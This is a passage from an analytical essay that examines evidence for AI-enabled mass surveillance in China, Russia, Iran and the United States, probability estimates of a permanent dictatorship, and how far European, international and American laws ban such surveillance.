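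This is close to the total surveillance that the first premise describes, and it shows how completely a state can control people it has already identified. According to the criminal charges against the family, police spent about $37,000 to stop their petitions. Spending as much on 55,000 households would cost $2 billion, almost four times the cost of having a language model read a billion people's messages for a year at the prices quoted earlier. Despite the surveillance, the Yangs took a letter to the national complaints office in Beijing in February 2023, and the mother later got as far as the leadership's compound before men in black tackled her.

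### Red codes and blank paper

During the pandemic, a phone app gave everyone in China a coloured health code that determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In June 2022, officials misused it against bank customers in Henan. Zhang reports in the South China Morning Post that the Communist Party's disciplinary body in the city of Zhengzhou found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 people to stop them from protesting about their frozen deposits. At least five officials were punished. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, explains that the codes kept some depositors out of the city and prevented others from demonstrating outside the banking regulator's office.

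In this case the authorities admitted the abuse, which is rare. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that three weeks later more depositors' codes turned red, and that many turned green again as soon as the depositors called a city hotline. This looks like a second round of the same abuse, though it could have been a technical fault. Hundreds of depositors still protested in Zhengzhou on 10 July, and security men dispersed them by force.

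Much larger protests began that November, after a fire in an Urumqi apartment building killed at least ten people. Pandemic barriers had reportedly kept them from escaping. Human Rights Watch's *China: Free "White Paper" Protesters* (2023) describes how thousands of people in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities held up blank sheets of paper and chanted slogans, some calling for the Communist Party to fall. Analysts estimated that China had about one surveillance camera for every two people by then.

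These protests suggest that surveillance on that scale doesn't reliably stop opposition from forming. One explanation, Kuran's, is that the fire made many people willing to protest at the same time, so the police had only days to find anyone. Chuang's *Beyond the White Paper* (2023) puts more emphasis on organisation. It describes a core of media-literate students from elite backgrounds who held perhaps dozens of protests on campuses across the country. If that account is right, the police failed to find the organisers in time.

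Surveillance was much more useful after the protests. Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters* describes a man in his twenties who went to a Beijing protest in a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket to avoid being followed. Police rang him the next day and said his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later three officers were at his door, although he had not told them where he lived. Police told another man, who had taken off his mask during the protest, that facial recognition had identified him.

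There is good evidence that police found protesters quickly, but often there are only guesses about which tools they used. A lawyer who advised protesters told AFP that the Beijing police may have used on-site phone scanners or records of health-code scans. A researcher interviewed by DW thought they could have asked phone companies which numbers had connected to a nearby mast. He said this method makes mistakes but is good enough for a government that wants to intimidate people and doesn't need to convict them. Police also used informants, and an officer who says facial recognition identified someone may be protecting an informant. Accounts from people who escaped detection are just as hard to interpret. One woman told CNN that she had kept her phone in airplane mode and that the police had not contacted her, but she was speaking only days after the protest.

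Most of the people the police traced received only a warning. Dozens of others were harassed or detained, and at least four women in Beijing faced a charge that carries up to five years in prison. The man in the balaclava said he was terrified and thought it would be very hard to get people to protest again. He may have been right, but a few days after the protests the government abruptly lifted most of its pandemic restrictions. The protesters lost their main grievance just as they learned that the police could find them, so nobody can say how much of the calm that followed was due to surveillance.

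Smaller protests remain common in China. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026), from the American pro-democracy organisation Freedom House, records 15,820 protests since June 2022, or more than ten a day. Homeowners, workers and rural residents lead most of them. Surveillance has not ended collective protest, though it may be one reason why so few of these disputes grow into a national movement.

### Moscow's metro and Iran's dress code

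Russia comes closer to the preventive repression that Dragu and Lupu model. In 2017 Moscow's government announced a network of 160,000 cameras, with more than 3,000 connected to facial recognition. Reuters' *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* reviewed over 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them after anti-government demonstrations in 2021. Most of the court files that relied on surveillance cite footage from the city, and only a few directly mention a facial recognition algorithm, so they are better evidence for the role of cameras than for the role of AI.

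In 2022 Russian police began using facial recognition to stop people before they could protest. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, knows of at least 595 cases in which authorities used facial recognition against dissenters, including 141 preventive detentions. Police made these preventive stops in the metro on national holidays or when opposition to the war in Ukraine was strong. Reuters interviewed 29 people who had been stopped in metro stations, and all but one understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. At least 14 said officials mentioned a system called Sfera.

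The European Court of Human Rights' *Use of facial-recognition technology breached rights of Moscow underground protestor* (2023) summarises the case of Glukhin, who travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure. Police used facial recognition to identify and later locate him, and a Russian court convicted him of failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. The European judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

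Many of the people police detained in advance had attended earlier protests, so the system was recognising faces the police already had reason to look for. That is much easier than discovering an organiser nobody suspects. Detaining known protesters can still weaken a movement, because experienced activists are hard to replace and some leave the country. One man moved to Germany after police repeatedly detained him in the metro. But Russia also threatened critics of the war with up to 15 years in prison, which would have discouraged protest even without cameras.

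Iranian authorities have used surveillance to enforce the rule that women wear headscarves. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that police and approved members of the public could use an app called Nazer to report women in vehicles who were not wearing them. The informer entered the number plate, place and time, and the car's owner received a text message warning that police could impound it. The app relies on people to report violations but automates the punishment. The mission also described drones over Tehran and facial recognition at the entrance to a university. Many women in Tehran still went out without headscarves in 2025, which suggests that being identified deters people less when many others are breaking the same rule.

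### The United States

American agencies have concentrated their new tools on immigrants and foreign visitors. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, draws on press reports about ELITE, an app that the data company Palantir supplies to the immigration enforcement agency ICE. The app shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be correct. The State Department has used similar technology in a programme called "catch and revoke", which examines visa holders' social media accounts and can lead to the loss of their visas.

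Ball points out that agencies also legally buy bulk datasets from companies, and that logging in to a delivery service even once with an anonymous social media account may link that account to the user's real name and perhaps their home address.

A third example is Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read licence plates. Its customers include police forces, shops and homeowners' associations, and Sania and colleagues report that its cameras are in more than 6,000 cities. Police must record a reason for each search of the data, but investigators have found entries too vague for an auditor to detect abuse. Local users and federal agencies also share data informally, which provides a way around state laws. Nobody is responsible for the whole network, so it is harder to control than a single government database. Much of the equipment a future government would need to track its opponents is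 already in place.

These are mostly capabilities, and there is weaker evidence that the government has used them to suppress domestic opposition. Epstein, who works for the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and is campaigning for a privacy law, writes that the companies Palantir and Babel Street use software that flags criticism of the Trump administration as suspicious activity. He doesn't show how often anyone acts on the results. Ball opens with a federal crackdown in which AI makes protest impossible, a scenario he clearly says is imaginary. He mentions the Minneapolis protests against ICE as the kind that could become impossible, but they took place while many of these tools were already in use.

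American police also face restrictions that Chinese police do not. In *Carpenter v. United States*, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to track someone's phone over an extended period. Epstein argues that the administration ignores such limits. Lawsuits and state laws can still expose or stop some uses of surveillance. The argument about permanent dictatorship concerns what would happen if those checks were gone.

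### Language models as readers

Most of these systems were designed before large language models became good at reading. There is still little direct evidence that governments use such models to monitor their own populations.

Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which publishes reports on customers it has banned. In February 2025 it described accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media. According to the sales material, the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 the company reported banning users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One had asked for help planning a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs. These requests show what some people wanted to build, but they do not establish that any police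 force had a working version.

OpenAI can see only the people who use its own service. A security agency that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers leaves no record with any company, so these reports are likely to describe careless officials and small contractors more often than the best-equipped agencies.

Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* mentions an Egyptian system that reportedly scans Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, WhatsApp and other services. It cites the system as an example of natural language processing, a term that covers simple keyword searches as well as modern language models.

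Intelligence agencies disclose even less. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that they "appear" to use AI to interpret huge quantities of public and private data, and that the AI can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets. The group pieced this together from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. The clearest statement came in 2024 from the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6, who said their agencies were using AI for tasks such as summarising and finding important information "in a sea of data". That is the job the National Security Agency could not do when Snowden leaked its files, though the two men did not say whose data they meant.

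Privacy International found that the British government exempts intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules. A system that read the messages of millions of people might therefore operate for years without the public knowing.

### Selling surveillance abroad

Much of China's surveillance system came from the United States, although China is often described as the main exporter of surveillance technology. Kang reports that American companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance firms over 25 years. IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor on the national police system known as the Golden Shield, and Landasoft copied an IBM program for analysing networks of suspects. The companies that responded said they had obeyed the export laws of the time. Sales slowed considerably from 2019, after sanctions over Xinjiang, but by then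 Chinese companies could replace many of the products, so the sanctions achieved much less than earlier export controls would have.

China now sells surveillance technology to other governments, including Iran and Russia. The best-known count dates from 2019, when Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, found Chinese companies supplying AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. His index covers technology ranging from traffic cameras to predictive policing, and the buyers included democracies, so it measures the spread of equipment but is weak evidence of repression.

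According to a procurement document found by Human Rights Watch, the state-owned company that built Xinjiang's IJOP won an order in January 2020 for a system of the same name in Yinchuan, a Chinese city of nearly three million people. The order was worth about $43 million, or about $15 per resident, which many governments could afford. But that price doesn't include the many officers needed to act on the system's alerts, and the document doesn't show how Yinchuan uses the system.

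Governments can also share access to a surveillance system. OVD-Info reports that Kyrgyzstan joined Russia's facial recognition system in 2023, so that cameras there could trace people on Russia's wanted list. Many Russians had fled to Kyrgyzstan to avoid the draft. Opponents of a dictatorship have long used exile to survive and organise against it, and such agreements could remove that option without one state conquering another.

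### Cases that never reach investigators

Investigators learn about surveillance from its victims, court files and leaks. These sources leave out people the system wrongly cleared and organisers it never noticed. They can also miss successes, because a secret police force that broke up a conspiracy by reading its messages would have good reason to keep that secret. The missing cases could therefore make AI surveillance look either more or less effective than it is.

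The choice of systems to study introduces another bias, because Sania and colleagues included only systems with enough public information in English. They found substantial information about testing for only two of their six systems, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam and British police vans with facial recognition. Outside experts had evaluated both, and Amsterdam dropped its system after audits found bias. No comparable audit of the systems in Xinjiang or Moscow is public, so the public learns about their faults only from leaked emails or people who have left the country.

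Sellers also exaggerate what their systems can do. In a 2008 presentation, Cisco said its products could identify over 90 per cent of online material from Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government, told Kang that technology companies had described their software as perfect and that this was "all a myth". Campaigners against surveillance have little incentive to question such claims, because their warnings are more alarming if the systems are powerful.

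Even a simple count of protests can be misleading. Freedom House recorded 846 protests in China in the second quarter of 2026, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier. But in February the government had ordered social media platforms to remove posts that incite "negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, then fell by half. If its chance of hearing about any given protest also fell by half, the actual number of protests may have risen by about 10 per cent.

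None of these investigations can show that surveillance saved a government. *AI-tocracy* compared Chinese prefectures that had bought different amounts of AI, but researchers can't compare China or Russia with the same country without the cameras. The strongest evidence would be a case in which a serious attempt to overthrow a government failed because AI exposed it, and the details would be in the security service's archives. Historians can study the Stasi's files because East Germany collapsed, but a dictatorship that surveillance had kept in power would still be keeping its files secret.

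## Estimates of how likely a permanent dictatorship is

Very few people have put a number on the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Caplan published an estimate in 2008, and 80,000 Hours later made its own. Surveys of AI experts contain many more figures, but nearly all of them measure something else.

### Caplan's 5 per cent

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He admitted that any answer involved guesswork. On Econlib, he added that readers who feared for their own future because of his chapter were taking him too seriously.

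A regime that lasts a thousand years may still fall, so Caplan's figure implies at most a 5 per cent chance that a permanent world government arises in that period. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes in a footnote, he says he would lower the figure to 3 per cent if genetic screening for personality became cheap and parents stayed free to use it as they wished, and raise it to 10 per cent if governments regulated it extensively. His estimate depends far more on the number of countries. He puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if that number does not fall over the thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one.

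These numbers imply that Caplan gives the world at most about a 20 per cent chance of becoming a single country, since 20 per cent of 25 per cent is 5 per cent, his whole estimate. His estimate is therefore mainly a judgement about political unification. None of his four examples involves AI or surveillance, and a surveillance ban would do little to change the chance of unification.

Caplan uses his estimate to warn that uniting the world against threats such as climate change could be more dangerous than the threats themselves. But his 25 per cent estimate covers every way the world could become a single country, including conquest by a totalitarian state, so the risk from a voluntary union of democracies could be much lower.

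### The 80,000 Hours calculation

80,000 Hours estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three chances:

- a 25 per cent chance that future technologies, particularly AI, make it technically possible for a regime to entrench itself
- a 25 per cent chance that, if so, a leader or group tries to do it
- a 5 per cent chance that they then gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

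The product is 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330. 80,000 Hours calls the calculation highly simplified and invites readers to substitute their own numbers. Doubling any one factor doubles the result, but the third has the most room to rise:

| Factor changed | Original value | Risk if it is 10% | Risk if it is 50% | Risk if it is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment is possible | 25% | 0.13% | 0.63% | 1.25% |
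| Someone tries | 25% | 0.13% | 0.63% | 1.25% |
| They succeed | 5% | 0.63% | 3.1% | 6.25% |

Someone who is certain that AI will make permanent rule possible, but accepts the other two numbers, would put the chance of a permanent dictatorship at only 1.25 per cent. To get a much higher estimate, they would need to assume a higher chance of success.

The 25 per cent estimate for an attempt looks low, given how many past rulers wanted to conquer the world or live for ever. If ten governments had the technology and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would be 65 per cent, and the overall risk would rise to about 0.8 per cent. But ten governments with the same technology would be rivals, which would make a decisive advantage harder to gain, so the three factors can't be adjusted entirely separately.

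The third factor also seems to leave out part of what worries 80,000 Hours. The organisation thinks the most likely danger may be a regime entrenched in one powerful country. Such a regime would need to control its own people and deter invaders, but it might never have a decisive advantage over other countries. The 0.3 per cent estimate may therefore be too low for the risk as 80,000 Hours defines it.

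80,000 Hours says the 5 per cent could be much higher or lower. This uncertainty raises the average, because the figure can fall by only five percentage points but could rise by many more. Someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the right figure is 5 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent, should use the average of 14 per cent, which makes the overall risk about 0.9 per cent.

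80,000 Hours gives a low chance of success partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. If an attempt would succeed 20 per cent of the time without any special effort to stop it (an invented number), the overall risk would be 1.25 per cent, and resistance would be preventing three quarters of it. The 0.3 per cent estimate already assumes that people will resist, so it isn't a reason not to. 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working entirely on this problem, though it suggested that some of the almost $1.2 trillion that NATO countries spent on their militaries in 2023 might count as work against it.

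Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that strikes and civil disobedience could also become less effective if the new rulers can replace workers with AI.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a much larger estimate in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025 and showed them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts who rated "power centralization" gave it, on average, an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the figure was 11 per cent.

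The 18 per cent estimate is 60 times the 80,000 Hours figure and covers a period about a twentieth as long, but it concerns a much broader outcome. Power centralisation here includes companies growing rich from AI while inequality increases. The experts could count harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or brought about "authoritarian lock-in", and it is unclear from their answers which of these they had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might belong at a higher severity level than a million deaths. They also put malicious surveillance under a different heading, with disinformation and censorship.

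The panel may have been too pessimistic in general. It gave every one of 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. (Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains forecasts that people can eventually check. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, and the median expert expected little change. But if AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that at least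 two more would become authoritarian, and a 5 per cent chance that at least three would. The other eight include the United States, Germany and India.

Experts who expected more authoritarian countries argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. These forecasts are about how dictatorships begin, and a country that was authoritarian in 2040 could be a democracy again by 2055. Still, if more great powers were authoritarian, more rulers could attempt permanent rule, which is a reason to raise the second factor in the 80,000 Hours calculation.

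| Source | Outcome | When it would happen | How long it must last | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Totalitarian world government | Within 1,000 years | At least 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Entrenched totalitarian rule | Within about a century | Indefinitely | 0.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation | Within 5 years | No minimum | 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Two more large economies turn authoritarian, given rapid AI progress | By 2040 | No minimum | About 25% |

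### What AI researchers worry about

In 2023 Katja Grace and the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers. According to America's New Majority Project's *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns*, 73 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. But the question was about the next 30 years (TIME, 2024), and a researcher could be extremely concerned about such a ruler while expecting him to fall within a decade.

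The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). It is unclear whether rule by a human dictator would count, since one human would still hold power. The audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question before the discussion began, and their median was about 50 per cent. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be unusually worried about it, so the tenfold difference may reflect who answered more than how high the risk is.

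Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* thought the 2023 survey's funding and the framing of its questions had biased it towards alarm. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it hid the topic in its invitations so that worried researchers would not be more likely to take part. But only 15 per cent of those it contacted responded.

Researchers answer very differently when nobody suggests a scenario to them. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent. Privacy accounted for 4.0 per cent of answers, the concentration of power for 3.9 per cent and existential risk for 3.4 per cent. The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, and none was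 specifically about surveillance or dictatorship.

This is consistent with the 73 per cent, because someone can be very concerned about ten things and name only one. But it suggests that few researchers think of AI-enabled dictatorship first.

More recent studies found greater concern about concentrated power, though they used smaller groups and different questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The two concerns the interviewees raised most often were the concentration of power and AI progress accelerating out of public view. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of expert opinion on European AI policy, 55 per cent of the panel were especially concerned about concentrated power as a risk to democratic societies.

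Many of these people seem to have companies in mind. The European panel named the concentration of power in a few major firms as one of the top emerging issues. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that nearly all the foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' July 2026 survey thought AI companies were already gaining power relative to the public sector, though they disagreed about almost everything else. A few dominant companies could help a dictator or rival him, so concern about them is poor evidence that people think permanent dictatorship is likely.

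In *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, seven speakers reasoned that a few organisations or states would control powerful AI and use it to monitor whole populations, which could lead to oppression that is "potentially permanent". Seven speakers are too few to show how many experts accept this argument.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

The two direct estimates are close when both are expressed per century, but they cover different outcomes. If Caplan's world government were equally likely to arise in each of the next ten centuries, his 5 per cent would be about 0.5 per cent per century, compared with 0.3 per cent from 80,000 Hours. But he requires a world government that lasts a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours requires permanent entrenchment and does not always require a world government. The estimates may also not be fully independent, since 80,000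 Hours quotes the figure from Caplan's chapter beside its own.

Nobody can check estimates of permanent dictatorship in time to learn from the result. Even a world government that took power today would not reach Caplan's thousand years until 3026, and nobody could ever confirm the endless rule that 80,000 Hours has in mind. The forecasts for 2040 will show how well the forecasters predict democratic collapse, but people who are good at predicting when democracies fail may not be good at predicting whether the regimes that replace them will last forever.

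These estimates show that thoughtful people consider the risk neither negligible nor likely, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish whether it is 0.03 per cent or 3 per cent this century.

### Is the risk large enough for a catastrophic-risk agenda?

An expected-loss standard measures a risk's importance by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. In Caplan's example on Econlib, if a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million lifetime risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion, even though no sensible person would worry much about it.

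One simple measure of a dictatorship's harm is the number of years people spend living under it. The figures in the table are invented, except for the 0.3 per cent, and are again based on the assumption that humanity will last another million years.

| Outcome | Probability | Expected years of life under dictatorship | The same, counting only the first 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 extra years in a country of 100 million | 10% | 300 million | 300 million |
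| 300 years over a billion people | 2% | 6 billion | 6 billion |
| Permanent rule over 8 billion people | 0.3% | 24 trillion | 7.2 billion |

If the distant future counts fully, permanent rule is 4,000 times as important as the 300-year regime, and it would still be 40 times as important if it were a hundred times less likely. The case for taking permanent dictatorship seriously therefore hardly depends on whether 80,000 Hours chose the right numbers. That is also a weakness, because the same reasoning would justify taking almost any imaginable threat to the whole future seriously, however poor the evidence for it.

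The probability matters more when deciding how to prioritise permanent dictatorship against other threats to humanity's whole future. A 0.3 per cent risk per century is about 30 times Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for natural existential catastrophes, which is high enough to deserve attention but not necessarily to be a top priority. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2 per cent if it is slow. The comparison is rough because humanity might recover from most such catastrophes.

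If a dictatorship would last only decades or centuries, the case for preventing it no longer depends on the value of the distant future. The expected harm is smaller but still enormous, and the evidence is better because dictatorships that last for decades are common. This risk belongs on an agenda that includes major wars and pandemics, but it belongs on one limited to existential catastrophe only as a factor that makes other catastrophes more likely. In the last column of the table, the 300-year regime matters almost as much as the permanent one, so someone who gives little weight to the distant future could reasonably treat them as equally urgent.

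A ban on AI surveillance could remove only the part of the risk of permanent dictatorship that depends on surveillance, and neither Caplan nor 80,000 Hours estimates how large that part is. To illustrate with an assumed figure, if a ban prevented a tenth of a 0.3 per cent risk, it would lower the chance of permanent dictatorship by 0.03 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,300, which is three times Ord's figure for all natural existential risk.

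## What surveillance bans cover in law

The fifth premise is that a ban on AI mass surveillance would make a permanent dictatorship less likely. Several bans already exist. How much they would help prevent one depends on which acts they forbid and whether they bind the secret services a would-be dictator would use.

### A worldwide promise

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) contains the broadest prohibition, which states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It has no exception for the police, the army or intelligence services. Under the same paragraph, people should make the final decision whenever the effects would be hard to reverse.

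UNESCO's Recommendation has no legal force. Member states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", and it sets no penalties. It also leaves mass surveillance undefined, so a government can claim that its own system targets only terrorists. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's 193 members include countries known for mass surveillance. China, a member, had built its surveillance system in Xinjiang years before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation.

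### Europe's rules for the police

The European Union's AI Act is binding law in 27 countries. Its current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy. Article 5 lists the prohibited uses, and five of them bear on state surveillance:

- live recognition of people in public places by their faces or other bodily features, for law enforcement
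- social scoring, meaning rating people over time by their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated area of life, or out of proportion to what they did
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras
- using people's faces or bodies to infer their political opinions, religion or certain other traits

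The ban on live recognition has three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in certain listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, the country must already have passed a law allowing the practice, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

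These rules would forbid what Russian police did in the Moscow metro, where they stopped people who had attended earlier protests. They would be much weaker against a government that calls its opponents terrorists, as officials in Xinjiang did.

Police may still run face recognition on recordings, under conditions set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A search must have some link to a crime, a threatened crime or a missing person, and officers may not take action against anyone solely because of a match. They need approval within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a suspect from objective facts. The crime need not be serious, so if a country criminalises unauthorised protest, its police have grounds to search for participants.

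When the Act was still a draft, the digital rights group CDT Europe called its distinction between live and later searches "arbitrary", according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. The group argued that police could stockpile images of faces and search them afterwards. China's blank-paper protests support this argument, since police rang one protester the day after he had marched, and a delay of a day does little to protect an organiser.

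The bans have applied since February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The rules on recordings were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the duties for this class of AI by 16 months, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The rules should therefore take effect in December 2027.

Breaking a ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a guide to the prohibitions. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion. A police force faces less risk, because each country decides how far such fines apply to its own public bodies.

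### The exemption for intelligence services

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a state agency or a private contractor does the work. An intelligence service could therefore run live face recognition in every station, or have a language model rate every citizen's loyalty, without breaking Article 5.

Other laws narrow this gap. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the exclusion conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court. The court held that a national security practice falls outside EU law only if the state carries it out without involving private companies. EU data protection law still applies when an agency analyses messages that a phone company collected. A system used by both intelligence agencies and police must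 comply with the AI Act.

Vogiatzoglou suspects that the exclusion may matter little in practice, because agencies depend on commercial suppliers, who may not find it profitable to build a separate product just for national security. This argument is less persuasive now than it was in 2024, because an agency can download a capable open-weight model instead of relying on a supplier.

The first binding international treaty on AI has a similar gap. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature that September. The treaty requires each country to consider whether a ban or moratorium is needed, but it doesn't ban any use of AI, while Amnesty wanted explicit prohibitions. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence altogether. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the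 Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption".

The drafters could have included national security. ECNL (2023), a centre for non-profit law, pointed out during the negotiations that the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council's main treaty, does cover it. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova examined the negotiating documents and found that protection weakened as the talks went on. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL told SecurityWeek that the final wording had so many caveats that it raised serious doubts about whether anyone could enforce it.

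The treaty isn't in force either. It needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch government's register of the treaty's parties, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, of which only the European Union had ratified. The Union is not a member of the Council, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from members. China, Russia and Iran have not signed.

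The European Convention on Human Rights binds European intelligence services, and people can take their governments to court under it, but it does not ban mass surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if there are strong enough safeguards at each stage.

### American cities and states

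Some American laws are stricter than Europe's, though they bind fewer agencies. In 2019 San Francisco banned city departments, including the police, from using face recognition, live or on recordings. Its elected board must also approve other surveillance technology before departments use it, and residents can sue over violations. The ordinance does not bind federal agencies, and it exempts federally controlled areas of the airport and port.

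Montana's Senate Bill 282, passed in 2025, stops state and local authorities from buying sensitive personal data, such as people's precise movements, that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. They can still get the data with a warrant, a court-issued subpoena or the owner's consent. Montana's own authorities can therefore no longer use the commercial route that Ball describes, but federal agencies such as ICE, the FBI and the National Security Agency can still buy the data.

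### Which capabilities the laws reach

The table covers only these texts. Most democracies also have wiretapping laws that require a warrant to read a particular person's messages, and data protection laws may restrict some of the other uses.

| Capability | UNESCO (voluntary) | EU AI Act (not intelligence services) | Council of Europe treaty (not in force) | US examples (not federal agencies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
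| Live face recognition | Covered if used for mass surveillance | Banned for police, with exceptions | No ban | Banned in San Francisco |
| Later searches of recordings | Covered if used for mass surveillance | Restricted from December 2027 | No ban | Banned in San Francisco |
| Reading private messages | Covered if used for mass surveillance | No specific ban | No ban | Montana authorities can't buy them |
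| Buying commercial data | Covered if used for mass surveillance | Only face databases built by scraping | No ban | Restricted in Montana |
| Predicting dissent | Covered if used for mass surveillance | Partly banned | No ban | No ban |
| AI agents that infiltrate groups | Covered if used for mass surveillance | Mostly allowed | No ban | No ban |

The AI Act only partly bans predicting dissent. The ban covers predictions of crime, so it doesn't apply to a list of people likely to organise a lawful strike. It also covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality, so police could argue that one suspicious message takes a case outside the ban. The Act's rule on social scoring may be more useful. A government that denied people train tickets because software rated them disloyal would probably break that rule, unless it could bring the scheme under the Act's national security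 exemption.

Infiltration is the largest gap. The Act bans AI that manipulates or deceives people in ways that distort their decisions and cause significant harm, but an agent that joins a chat group and only listens doesn't do that. Another article requires AI systems to tell people they are talking to a machine, but it exempts systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crimes.

Legislators have written the most detailed rules about facial recognition in public places, a visible form of surveillance that campaigners can photograph. The lock-in argument is more about private communication, where opponents organise and officers plot coups. It is also mainly about secret services, and the only text in the table that covers them is voluntary.

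### A ban written against lock-in

A ban meant to prevent lasting dictatorship would need to be based on what the data allow a government to do, because any list of sensors soon goes out of date. It could prohibit the state from using AI to assess the political views or associations of people it has no individual reason to suspect, whether the data come from cameras, messages or purchases.

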